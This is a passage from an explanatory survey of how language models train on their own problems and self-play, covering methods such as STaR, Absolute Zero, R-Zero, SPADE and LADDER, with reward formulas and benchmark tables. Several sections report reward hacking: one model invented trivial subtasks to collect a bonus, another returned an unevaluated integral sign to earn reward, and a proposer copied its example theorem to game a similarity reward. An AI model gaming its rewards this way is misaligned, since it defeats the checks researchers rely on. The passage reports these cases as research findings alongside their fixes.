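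Rewarding subtasks can also go wrong. When Gandhi and colleagues added a bonus for the number of subtasks solved, the model created many easy, unnecessary ones, and its success on the main task fell sharply after 40 training steps. Basing the bonus on the share of subtasks solved prevented this.

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, tried to reduce the need for an outside judge. Before delegating a subtask, their model writes a list of weighted criteria for success, which it later uses to score the result. Because the same model writes the criteria, applies them and does the work, the criteria could easily become too generous. To prevent this, the researchers periodically had the model attempt the same subtask several times, and trained it to write criteria that ranked verified successes above verified failures.

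On a set of text-based coordination tasks, this raised average success from 51.9% with Gandhi and colleagues' method to 65.1%, with about a quarter as many calls to the outside judge. Part of the gain came from an extra reward for handing over substantial parts of the work. Without any training on verified results, the model's own criteria gave 51.1%, no better than the earlier method. On the crafting tasks, success fell from 74.8% to 65.8% when a reward was added for criteria that merely spread the scores widely. A model can take over much of the judging, but in these tests it needed some outside results to learn from.

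Formal mathematics avoids this difficulty because a program can check every part of a proof. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025), a general language model sketches a proof as a series of smaller statements in Lean, a formal language for mathematics. The system tries to prove each statement separately and also uses the statements as training problems. Lean rejects a faulty proof of any part, so errors can't build up unnoticed as they do in the permutation example.

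### Longer tasks with equally easy parts

Some tasks get longer without their parts getting harder. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) trained a model that keeps a long text outside its input, writes code to divide it up, and calls copies of itself to read the pieces. An earlier version, in *Recursive Language Models* (2025), had learned from a much larger model's examples. The 2026 model learned from its own attempts through reinforcement learning. Training changed only how it divided the work, not how the copies read the pieces.

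After training on short texts, it did well on texts 2 to 64 times longer, while a model that read everything directly improved much less. On a task where the correct label for each piece was known, the copies were about as accurate on the long texts as on the short ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the approach works when every call gives the model a task it can already do reliably. The transport question may not meet that condition, because comparing costs or forecasting demand could be almost as hard as choosing between the designs.

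## Does practice on easy problems carry over to hard ones?

Experiments give different answers depending on what makes the hard problems harder. Some problems are harder because the same procedure has to run for longer, as with adding two 100-digit numbers instead of two 10-digit ones. Others combine skills that the model has only practised separately, such as finding a fact in a text and remembering a related one. Still others need an idea that the easier practice didn't contain.

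### Longer versions of the same procedure

In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add numbers. They first trained it on two million correct sums of up to 16 digits. In each later round, the network answered 50,000 problems one digit longer than before, then trained on its own answers together with the earlier data. Although nobody checked those answers, the network eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly. The method works because a network that has learned sums of a certain length can usually solve slightly longer ones, and it can train on those answers in the next round.

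The network wrote these sums backwards, starting with the units, so each new digit depended on only two digits and a carry. In the usual order, the first digit of the answer can depend on a carry that starts in the units. When Lee and colleagues used the usual order and started from 10 digits, accuracy collapsed within a few rounds.

The researchers noticed that most wrong answers to longer problems were too short, because the network had left out digits or steps. They therefore discarded any answer noticeably shorter than the longest one in its batch. With this filter, the network stayed above 98% accuracy on ordinary sums of up to 70 digits.

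Multiplication needed a stronger filter, because without one, accuracy on 6-by-6-digit problems was only 13.7% after seven rounds. The researchers trained five networks from different random starts and kept an answer only if at least four of them gave it. On 5-by-6-digit problems, the networks were right 31% of the time on average, but the answers that passed this vote were right 93.3% of the time. A long multiplication problem has a huge number of possible wrong answers, so networks that make different mistakes rarely give the same one.

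| Task | Hardest problems in the initial training | Hardest problems reached | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, written backwards | 16 digits | 100 digits | None |
| Copying a string of digits | 10 digits | Over 120 digits | None |
| Ordinary addition | 10 digits | About 75 digits | Length |
| Multiplication with written steps | 5 × 5 digits | 10 × 10 digits | Length and voting |
| Finding the shortest path in a maze | 9 moves | 30 moves | Voting |

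In the maze task, voting among three networks worked about as well as a program that checked the path.

Some wrong answers still get through, and the network memorises them. Its accuracy on sums it had once got wrong fell further in later rounds. If enough errors build up, each round produces worse data than the last until the loop fails, which Lee and colleagues call an error avalanche. When they added errors on purpose, the network tolerated many more after 20 rounds than after five.

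The network could also take larger steps as training went on. Adding several sizes of problem at once reduced the rounds needed for 10-by-10-digit multiplication from 41 to 19. However, the researchers chose the step sizes using the network's true accuracy, which a loop without correct answers could not measure.

People supplied all the problems and knew exactly how hard each one was. The method fails if the network can't solve even slightly harder problems, as it did when the network had to multiply without writing down intermediate steps.

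Length is only a rough guide to difficulty. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to reach a target. The training puzzles had three or four numbers, and a program checked the answers. After training, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 94% of puzzles with four numbers, 68% with five and 41% with six at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32).

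Among four-number expressions, accuracy depended heavily on structure. When the smallest model answered by dividing one pair of numbers by another, as in (A + B)/(C − D), it was right 88% of the time. When it divided a single number by an expression made from the other three, as in A/(B − C/D), it was right 61% of the time. Park and colleagues suggest this is because the model writes from left to right, so it must commit to dividing A before it has written the expression that A is divided by.

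### New combinations of known skills

To test combination separately from length, Park and colleagues removed every puzzle based on the pattern A/B + C from the training data, including the four-number versions. The model learned to use the pattern anyway. Before training, it could write such expressions but hardly ever used them for the right puzzles.

Two studies that test skill combination more directly seem to disagree. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, conclude that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills once it has learned each one. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, find that practising single skills helps little on tasks that combine them.

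Cheng and colleagues wrote biographies of invented people, so the facts could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. The questions involved two skills, recalling facts from biographies in the training data and using facts from a text supplied with the question. A compound question required both. For example, the text might name a magazine's new chief editor, and the model would have to recall who her business partner was and what that person did for a living.

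They first trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on worked answers and tested it on compound questions:

| Worked answers used in training | Familiar sequences of relations | New sequences of familiar relations | Sequences with a relation absent from the training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each skill separately | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| Compound questions | 90% | 76% | 18% |

Learning the two skills separately was not enough for the models to combine them. Cheng and colleagues then trained the models on 12,800 compound questions using reinforcement learning, rewarding only the right final answer. The model that had learned both skills nearly doubled its accuracy on all three kinds of question. Models that had learned only one skill improved much less. Models that had instead seen worked answers to some compound questions gained almost nothing, although they had started with similar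 scores.

A model's score before reinforcement learning can therefore be a poor guide to how much it will gain. Sprague, Lu and colleagues (2025) report a similar result in *SkillFactory* for checking an answer and trying again. They rearranged a model's own right and wrong attempts into examples of this behaviour and trained the model on them. This training lowered the model's score at first, but after reinforcement learning it did better on harder versions of the task.

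He and colleagues used exercises with data structures, which programs use to store information. In a single-skill task, the model inserts or deletes one item. In a compound task, it performs a series of these operations and is rewarded only if the final result is correct. The researchers trained one copy of a model on single operations and another on compound tasks, for the same number of steps. Training on single operations improved performance on those operations but helped little or not at all on tasks that mixed insertions and deletions. Training on compound tasks improved performance on the mixed tasks and maintained or improved it on single operations.

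The gap was widest when a task split into branches whose results the model later had to combine. Every model could do the individual operations almost perfectly, but the accuracy of the model trained only on those operations soon fell to almost zero as the tasks grew. The model trained on compound tasks did much better, though its accuracy also fell sharply.

He and colleagues attribute the difference partly to errors that add up over a series of steps, as in the permutation example, and partly to situations that single-skill practice rarely covers. Suppose an awkward arrangement of data appears in 1% of single-operation exercises, and a model handles it wrongly 20% of the time but makes no other mistakes. The model fails only 0.2% of single-operation exercises, but if every compound task produces that arrangement twice, it fails 36% of compound tasks. Conversely, a model that completes a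 whole series correctly must have got the first operation right, so success on compound tasks implies some success on single ones.

The two studies differ in design more than in their results:

| | Cheng and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the single skills | Worked answers about invented people | Mostly the model's earlier training |
| After practice on single skills only | 24–35% on compound questions | Little or no gain on mixed operations |
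| After reinforcement learning on compound tasks | Large gains if the model had learned both skills | Gains on compound tasks, with single skills kept or improved |

In both studies, models did not reliably combine single skills without practice on compound tasks. Reinforcement learning on compound tasks worked when the model already had the single skills. Cheng and colleagues had to teach those skills first, because a model could not learn by trial and error whom an invented person had married. The models of He and colleagues could already insert and delete items. Compound practice helped those models only modestly when the test tasks needed skills that were missing from training.

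He and colleagues found the same pattern in a small test on a more practical task. Training a model to make one call to a software tool at a time did not prepare it well for requests that needed several calls, but training it on those harder requests helped with both kinds.

Practising skills separately worked much better in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), where Sun, Cao and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model to write programs that simulate objects bouncing inside a polygon-shaped box. In some training problems the box moved, and others had gravity or several objects. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 60–70% of problems that combined these features in ways it had never practised, such as a moving box with gravity, up from almost none before training.

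Sun and colleagues say this is because a program for the new problem can combine parts of programs for the old ones. The computer also runs the simulation, so the model doesn't have to track every bounce. In the data-structure tasks, the model had to work through every operation itself.

### Problems that need a new idea

Sun and colleagues trained their model only on basic bouncing problems. The harder test problems had more complicated shapes, faster movement and more objects:

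| Test problems | Solved after training |
|---|---|
| Basic, the training level | 70–85% |
| Easy | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | Single digits |
| Qualitatively new dynamics | Near zero |

For the bottom row, the researchers chose special starting conditions, such as one that makes an object bounce straight up and down forever. They argue that these cases require the model to discover a new principle. This is debatable, because a precise enough simulator should handle such a path like any other, so some failures may come from numerical errors. The experiment also used one fairly small model and only 300 training steps, so it provides little evidence about the limits of larger systems.

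Another experiment by Sun and colleagues shows that a model can learn a procedure it had never managed to carry out. Manufactoria, a puzzle based on a 2010 computer game, asks for a program that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented the programming language, so no model could have seen solutions in pretraining. In one group of puzzles, the program must accept tapes that contain a given sequence of colours. At first, the model failed all 128 attempts at every test puzzle in this group.

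Rewarding only programs that passed every test taught the model nothing, because none of its programs did. Rewarding the share of tests passed helped it improve at first, but progress stopped after about 100 steps with hardly any complete solutions. The researchers then switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, which the model now found occasionally. Its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. This result is important evidence in the dispute over whether reinforcement learning creates new ability or only brings out ability the model already had from pretraining.

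Easier puzzles could replace the partial rewards, but only if they exercised something the target puzzles needed. After some basic puzzles, one copy of the model practised recognising patterns of colours, and another practised reading the colours as binary digits and comparing the numbers. These two groups of puzzles are about equally hard for language models. The copy that practised patterns then mastered the target puzzles, while the other copy's success rate stayed low.

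Partial rewards have limits too. On a harder group of puzzles, the model passed a few more tests but never wrote a complete solution.

### Building steps towards a hard problem

If suitable easier problems don't exist, a model can try to write them itself. Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025), in *LADDER*, did this for integrals. Starting from a hard integral, a model writes easier variants, then easier variants of those, for two or three levels. The paper gives this example:

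- Original: ∫ (x² + 1)/(x⁴ + 2x² + 1) dx
- First variant: ∫ x²/(x⁴ + 1) dx
- Second variant: ∫ 1/(x² + 1) dx
- Third variant: ∫ 1/x² dx

The example also shows that a variant meant to be easier may not be. The original's denominator is (x² + 1)², so the integral simplifies to the second variant. The first variant is harder than both. Simonds and Yoshiyama say that many variants turned out much harder than intended, and that about 8% of those in their first experiment were effectively unsolvable. The unsolvable variants wasted computation but did little harm, because a problem that the model never solves earns no reward.

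A program checks the answers numerically. If F is a correct answer for a function f, the change in F over a short interval must equal the area under f on that interval. The program compares the two on five random intervals. Checking F this way is much easier than finding it, but the model still found loopholes. Early in the work, it could earn a reward by returning the integral sign, until the researchers blocked such answers.

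In the first experiment, a Llama model with three billion parameters started with ten integrals and about 500 variants of each. Reinforcement learning on the variants raised its accuracy on 100 other integrals from 1% to 82%. When the model trained on only the ten original integrals, its accuracy never rose above 3% and fell to 0% within 30 steps.

The starting score was so low partly because the researchers had chosen integrals that the model could not solve. The successful run also had both easier problems and about 500 times as many of them, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects. A fairer test would have used thousands of integrals as hard as the originals. The model still struggled to combine several techniques or find an unfamiliar substitution, which most of the unsolved integrals required.

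In the second experiment, a model with seven billion parameters trained on variants of old questions from the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition. Its score on the 2025 qualifying exam rose from 50% to 73%. For each question it still got wrong, the researchers generated about 800 variants and trained the model on them for 100 steps. This raised the score to 90%, but they counted a question as solved if a correct answer appeared at any point during that training. The extra practice still worked better than giving the model 100 attempts at each question. Without the earlier training on variants, the model solved none of these questions, even with the extra practice.

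AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving system, also practises on variants of a problem it is trying to solve. This approach suits subjects where a program can check the answer to any new problem.

Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, built steps without such a program. They collected competition mathematics problems that a Llama model with three billion parameters had failed in all 128 attempts. One copy of the model, the proposer, writes new problems together with answers. Another copy, the solver, trains on them. (The paper calls them the teacher and the student.) The proposer never sees the hard problems, but its reward depends on them:

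1. The proposer writes four sets of 64 problems.
2. For each set, a solver trains on the problems for ten steps and then attempts a sample of the hard problems.
3. The proposer's reward for the set is the solver's gain in accuracy on that sample, averaged over four separate training runs.
4. The solver normally returns to its earlier state. If the average gain over recent rounds exceeds one percentage point, an improved solver becomes the new starting point, and the proposer has to find problems that help it further.

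To test the problems that had led to these improvements, the researchers trained fresh solvers on them and on half of the hard problems. They then tested these solvers on the other half. The table shows pass@32 for hard problems from two collections, MATH and HARP:

| Training | MATH | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 6.4% |
| Hard problems only | 9.6% | 8.2% |
| Hard problems only, with four times as many attempts | 12.4% | Not tested |
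| With problems from a proposer rewarded for moderate difficulty | 14.1% | 9.6% |
| With problems from a proposer rewarded for the solver's progress | 18.9% | 12.3% |
| With 6,750 problems written by people | 22.0% | 16.2% |

The untrained model solves a few of these problems when it tries them again. Failing a problem 128 times doesn't mean the model can't solve it, since a problem with a 0.5% solve rate has about an even chance of going unsolved in 128 attempts.

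The gain is small in absolute terms. On MATH, the solver's chance of solving a problem in one attempt rose from 0.3% to 1.7%. Results varied a lot between runs, especially when the solver made extra attempts at the hard problems, so the advantage over that method is less certain than it looks from the averages. Training on problems developed for HARP also helped on a third collection, OlympiadBench, where pass@32 was 12.0%, compared with 6.9% after training on the hard problems alone.

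Another language model judged only about a third of the proposer's answers correct. The proposer rewarded for moderate difficulty got 55% right, but its problems were much less varied and helped less. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that clear and varied questions matter more than correct answers when a model is stuck. Writing useful practice problems also seems to be a separate skill from solving hard ones, because the trained proposer was no better at the hard problems than the original model.

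The untrained model sometimes wrote equally useful problems, but less reliably. Making it reliable required 16 short training runs per round just to calculate the proposer's rewards, and the whole process took at least two days on 32 high-end GPUs for a small model.

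## How do language models set and solve their own problems?

Self-play systems for language models combine the older ideas of training a model on its own successful solutions and having one agent set tasks for another.

### Learning from one's own correct answers

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, worked with GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters. They gave it a set of questions with known answers and about ten examples of written reasoning. Each round of their loop has four steps:

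1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for every question.
2. A program discards the attempts whose answers are wrong.
3. The model retries the questions it got wrong, this time with the correct answer as a hint. If the new reasoning reaches that answer, the program keeps it and deletes the hint.
4. A fresh copy of the original model trains on everything the program kept, and this copy starts the next round.

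This resembles expert iteration, with the filter in place of search. The attempts that pass the filter are better on average than the model's usual attempts, so the model can train on them. Without the hints, the loop stops once the model can't solve any new questions.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-J with a few worked examples | 36.6% |
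| GPT-J trained to answer directly | 60.0% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% |
| GPT-3, about 30 times larger, trained to answer directly | 73.0% |

On school mathematics problems, accuracy rose only from 3.1% to 10.7%, and the hints made little difference.

The filter checks only the answer, not the reasoning, so a random guess among five options passes a fifth of the time. If a model reasons soundly on 40% of the questions and guesses on the rest, lucky guesses make up 12 of every 52 attempts that pass, or almost a quarter. Zelikman and colleagues tried to collect more correct answers by making the model's output more random, but this let in more bad reasoning and produced worse models.

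The loop also needs a model that already does better than chance. GPT-2, an older and weaker model, couldn't begin to improve, even on arithmetic. People still had to supply every question and its answer.

### One agent sets tasks for another

In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017) removed the need for people to supply tasks, though in small simulated worlds without language. Two policies, Alice and Bob, take turns controlling the same character. Alice moves around, perhaps opening a door or switching on a light, and then stops. Bob must either undo what Alice did or, after a reset, repeat it. Because Alice sets each task by doing it, any task that Bob has to repeat is possible.

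If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, their rewards, apart from a scaling factor, are:

- Bob: −t_B
- Alice: max(0, t_B − t_A)

Bob earns more by finishing quickly, and Alice earns more when Bob is slow. They share a step limit in each episode, and if Bob fails, his time t_B is counted as all the steps Alice didn't use. With a limit of 30 steps, Alice earns 20 (25 − 5) if Bob fails at a 5-step task, but only 10 (20 − 10) if he fails at a 10-step task. Alice therefore does best by finding the shortest task Bob can't yet do, which is also a sensible one for him to learn next.

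The researchers tested this in a corridor with 25 positions. When Alice moved at random, Bob learned quickly at first but then stalled, because Alice never set long walks. A trained Alice also began with short walks, but set longer ones as Bob improved. In several other environments, practice with Alice reduced the number of attempts Bob needed to learn a task the researchers had chosen.

### Absolute Zero, step by step

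*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied both ideas to a language model that writes all of its own training problems. The same model proposes and solves the problems, with different instructions for each role. Every problem comes from a program, an input and the program's output for that input.

Suppose a program adds up the squares of the even numbers in a list. For the input [1, 2, 3, 4], it returns 4 + 16 = 20. Hiding different parts of the triplet gives three types of task:

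| Task type | What the solver sees | What it must find | How Python checks the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and [1, 2, 3, 4] | The output | Compares it with 20 |
| Abduction | The program and 20 | An input that gives 20 | Runs the program on it, so [2, 4] also passes |
| Induction | Some inputs with their outputs, and a short description | The program | Runs it on inputs the solver has not seen |

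The loop starts from one triplet, whose program returns its input unchanged. Zhao and colleagues say the model could have started without even this. It first writes a stock of triplets without any training, and then repeats these steps:

1. The proposer reads a few earlier triplets and writes a program and an input, with instructions to make them different from the examples. For induction, it takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description.
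2. Python runs the program. It rejects programs that crash, use certain risky software packages, or give different outputs on two runs. For the rest, the output becomes the correct answer.
3. The model attempts each new task several times as the solver, and its solve rate determines the proposer's reward.
4. The solver earns 1 for each correct answer, with penalties for wrong or badly formatted ones.
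5. Training updates the model's single set of weights using the rewards from both roles.

Python computes the answers, so the proposer can set problems it can't solve itself. In Sundaram and colleagues' system, the proposer had to write its own answers, which were mostly wrong. Running a task in Python doesn't show whether it is worth practising, so the proposer's reward has to favour tasks that are.

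### From rewards to changes in the model

Many of these systems update their models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and a program gives each one a reward r. The answer's advantage measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

A = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group)

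If 2 of 8 answers are right and get a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

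To keep the changes small, GRPO compares each answer's probability under the new weights with its probability under the weights that produced it. Call this ratio ρ. In the version that Liu, Yu and colleagues describe in *SPADE* (2026), training maximises the average of

min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where clip replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. If ε is 0.2, a good answer brings no further benefit once it has become 20% more likely. A separate penalty keeps the model from moving too far from a fixed reference copy.

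When all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero. With eight attempts, the advantages of the right answers add up to about 2.6 if one is right, 3.5 if two are right and 4 if four are right. Problems of medium difficulty therefore have the most influence on the model, which is one reason to reward a proposer for writing them.

Absolute Zero uses a variant called Task-Relative REINFORCE++, which compares each reward with the average for the same role and task type. This gives six averages, so the proposer's rewards never affect the average used for the solver. Each task needs only one training attempt. Under GRPO, a right answer gets three times as much credit when 2 of 8 attempts succeed as when 6 of 8 do, whereas Absolute Zero's variant gives the same credit for right answers to an easy and a hard deduction task.

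### R-Zero and two ways to reward a proposer

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains two copies of a base model without a code interpreter. One copy writes questions, mainly in mathematics, and the other answers them. According to *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026), the copies train in turn, and each stays fixed while the other learns.

R-Zero has no answer key for newly written questions, so its solver answers each one several times and the system treats the most common answer as correct. If the solver usually makes the same mistake on a question, it will train on that mistake. According to VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling*, 79% of the answers chosen this way were right in the first round, and the share fell as the questions got harder.

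Both systems base the proposer's reward on s, the share of attempts that succeed. Absolute Zero pays 1 − s, or nothing if s is 0 or 1. *Learning What to Practice* (2026), which builds on R-Zero, gives R-Zero's main reward as

1 − 2·|s − 1/2|

With eight attempts, the rewards are:

| Successful attempts | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Cannot happen |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
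| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero counts an attempt as successful if Python confirms the answer, while R-Zero counts it as successful if it matches the solver's most common answer. At least one attempt therefore always succeeds in R-Zero, and a question earns the full reward if the solver gives the same wrong answer in four out of eight attempts.

Zhao and colleagues say that their formula favours tasks of moderate difficulty, although it pays most for a task the solver gets right only once. The explanation is that very hard tasks usually produce no successes and so earn nothing. If a task's true solve rate is p, its average reward over eight attempts is

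(1 − p) − (1 − p)^8

The expected reward for Absolute Zero's proposer is highest when the solver has about a 26% chance of solving the task. Absolute Zero therefore pushes its proposer towards harder tasks than R-Zero does, as long as the majority answers from R-Zero's solver are right.

A proposer could also exploit either reward by writing one good question repeatedly. R-Zero subtracts a penalty for questions that closely resemble others in the same batch, while Absolute Zero relies on instructing the proposer to write something different. *Beyond Uncertainty* adds a bonus for questions on which several versions of the solver disagree.

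### What the two systems gained

Zhao and colleagues tested Absolute Zero on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks, and took the mean of the two subject averages. All the models below have seven billion parameters:

| Starting model | Further training | Training problems from outside | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | None | 0 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | SimpleRL-Zoo | 8,500 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | Absolute Zero | 0 | 46.8 |
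| Qwen2.5 | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | None | 0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | AceCoder, better of two versions | 22,000 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | Absolute Zero | 0 | 50.4 |

The paper's headline result is that Absolute Zero (last row) beat the best earlier model, Open-Reasoner-Zero, by 1.8 points, but the two started from different models. From the same starting model, Absolute Zero scored 1.8 points lower than Open-Reasoner-Zero, though it used no collected problems. When both started from the coding model, Absolute Zero did much better than AceCoder. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 scored 46.7 on the same tests, almost the same as Absolute Zero from the base model.

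Larger coding models gained more from Absolute Zero. The average score rose by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters (from 35.0), 10.2 for 7 billion (from 40.2) and 13.2 for 14 billion (from 40.1). Much of the gain was in mathematics, which the self-made tasks didn't cover directly. The 14-billion-parameter model gained 22.8 points in mathematics and 3.6 in coding. Llama 3.1, which started at 16.0, gained 3.2 points from Absolute Zero and 4.5 from training on collected mathematics problems. The Llama model also sometimes wrote worrying statements in its reasoning, which the researchers call an "uh-oh moment".

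For R-Zero, Huang and colleagues included a useful comparison, in which the solver trained on questions from a challenger that had received no training itself. The project page for *R-Zero* gives these averages on mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| Questions from an untrained challenger | 44.4 | 51.9 |
| R-Zero, round 1 | 48.1 | 53.4 |
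| R-Zero, round 2 | 48.4 | 53.8 |
| R-Zero, round 3 | 49.1 | 54.7 |

Training the challenger clearly helped the smaller model. For the larger model, an untrained challenger was enough to produce more than half of the first round's gain. Most of the improvement came in that round, and the smaller model's average score across mathematics and general reasoning fell slightly in the third.

### Other sources of tasks

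Neither Absolute Zero nor R-Zero gets new information about the world from outside. Absolute Zero learns what its programs do when they run, and R-Zero has only the solver's own answers. Later systems aim for richer tasks or better ways to check them.

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) returns to play against an opponent. One model plays both sides of tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. The rules determine who wins. As in board-game self-play, the opponent improves with the learner, and training against fixed opponents didn't work.

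One seat in a game may have an advantage, as the first player does in tic-tac-toe. SPIRAL keeps a running average of the results for each seat in each game and subtracts it from the reward, so a win from the worse seat counts for more. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning after about 200 training steps.

SPIRAL raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0% to 44.5%. Imitating 25,000 games played by a larger model raised it to 39.7%. Self-play on Kuhn poker alone raised it to 43.4%, although the game has only three cards and can't contain much mathematics. Liu and colleagues found that the model used some general reasoning habits, such as working through cases and calculating expected values, in both the games and mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already had further training, gained only 2 points.

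SPICE brings in outside knowledge by giving the proposer documents to turn into questions. In Self-Play SWE-RL, a model creates software bugs and then learns to repair them. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), the proposer writes questions that require a search engine, and the paper reports performance that matches or exceeds strong supervised methods. *MM-Zero* (2026) adds a third role, a coder that writes programs to draw pictures for the solver to reason about.

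*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses planning problems, such as how to schedule work at the lowest cost. The proposer writes each problem both in words and as equations, and specialised software finds the best solution to the equations. The solver sees only the words and has to work out the equations itself. Jiang and colleagues found that rewarding the proposer for a problem's structure, such as constraints that share variables, worked better than rewarding it based on solve rate. The software doesn't check that the words match the equations, so if the wording describes a slightly different problem, a solver that reads it correctly will lose reward.

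SPADE's proposer writes whole environments instead of single questions. Each environment is a Python program that describes a situation, responds to the solver's actions and decides when the solver has succeeded. The proposer also writes a hint that helps without giving away the answer. The solver attempts the environment with and without the hint, and the difference in its average score is part of the proposer's reward. In one case, the hint raised the average from 0.30 to 0.65. The proposer earns nothing from this part of the reward if the environment is impossible or the solver always succeeds without the hint, because the hint can't raise the score.

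The hint can also expose games of chance. If the solver has to guess the result of a coin toss, it will win half the time, which looks like ideal difficulty, but no honest hint will improve its score. But the hint accounts for only 40% of SPADE's proposer reward. The other 60% depends on how close the solver's success rate is to a range of 40% to 60%, so a coin-toss game would still earn that part of the reward.

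SPADE starts each new game from one of 15,000 documents on mathematics and science. The documents made the games much more varied. On a scale where 1 means that every game is effectively different, SPADE's games scored 0.68 with documents and 0.04 without them.

The largest SPADE model, with 30 billion parameters, raised its average score on eight benchmarks from 50.2% to 58.3%, compared with 53.0% after training on a fixed set of environments built by people. Its scores rose by 14 to 18 points on three of the four sets of generated puzzles, which resemble the training games, and by about 1 point on competition mathematics. In a separate run on environments that require software tools, the same model's score on ACEBench-Agent, a test of tool use, rose from 62.0% to 75.9%. Liu and colleagues take these results as evidence that self-play can work beyond small models.

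### Rewarding tasks that move the solver in a useful direction

A solver can learn very different things from two tasks with the same solve rate. Sundaram and colleagues measured each task's usefulness directly by training copies of the solver, which took a lot of compute. *CompassPlay* (September 2026) estimates usefulness without extra training runs.

The method relies on gradients. A model's loss on a solution is a number that is lower when the model finds the solution more likely, and its gradient g lists how the loss would change with each weight. A training step moves the weights a small distance η against this gradient. If g_ref is the gradient for a set of reference problems that represent the skills the researchers want, then a step on the new task lowers the reference loss by about

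η·(g · g_ref)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

Suppose a model has only two weights and the reference gradient is (3, 4). A task with gradient (4, 3) has a dot product of 12 + 12 = 24 with the reference, so practising it should help. A task with gradient (−4, 3) gives −12 + 12 = 0, so practising it should make no difference to the reference problems, even if it is equally hard. A task with gradient (8, 6) gives 48, but its gradient points in the same direction as the first task's and is only twice as long. CompassPlay divides the dot product by the lengths of both gradients, which leaves the cosine of the angle between them, so both useful tasks score 0.96.

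In the coding experiments, CompassPlay kept Absolute Zero's setup and changed only the proposer's reward. The reference set was 32 mathematics problems with solutions, which the proposer never saw and the solver never trained on. The table shows average accuracy late in training:

| Training | Coding | Mathematics | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 40.5% | 0 |
| Only the solver's reward | 55.0% | 48.0% | 70 |
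| With Absolute Zero's proposer reward | 56.9% | 47.7% | 71 |
| With CompassPlay's proposer reward | 58.4% | 50.4% | 95 |

Absolute Zero's proposer reward added about 2 points in coding and nothing in mathematics. Most of the gain came from the solver's practice on whatever tasks the model wrote, although the researchers ran the solver-only version just once. CompassPlay did better on average on all eight benchmarks, but its mathematics scores varied between runs by about as much as its advantage. It also used more computation, and after about 69 GPU-hours for each method, its lead was 1 point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics.

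A second experiment, on theorem proving in Lean, exposed a weakness in the reward. The proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved and wrote a new one based on it. The reference gradient came from the proof of that same example theorem, so the proposer could match it most easily by writing the theorem again. After 75 rounds, 96% of the new theorems that qualified for a reward were near-copies of the example. Many differed only in the names of the theorem and its variables.

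The proposer copied when the example in its instructions also defined its reward, a setup the coding experiments had avoided. Examples alone did not cause the copying. With a reward based on difficulty, the proposer saw the same kind of examples, yet near-copies fell below 1% within 40 rounds.

To stop the copying, the researchers multiplied the reward by 1 − J, where J is the number of distinct symbols and words that the two theorems share, divided by the number that appear in either. An exact copy earns nothing. From round 60 on, near-copies stayed below 0.5%, and the system needed 93 rounds to prove as many of the target theorems as it had in 150 rounds with the difficulty reward alone. Rewarding only novelty also prevented copying, but the solver proved fewer theorems than with the difficulty reward alone.

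## What has self-play achieved in machine-checked mathematics?

Lean provides a self-play system with much of what the rules of a game provide a game-playing program. Someone writes a mathematical statement in Lean's formal language, then builds a proof from tactics, commands that each move the argument forward a step. After every tactic, Lean lists the available facts and the goals that still need proof. Once no goals remain, a small program called the kernel checks the whole proof. The system therefore needs no answer key, and a proof that passes is correct even if it looks odd to a mathematician.

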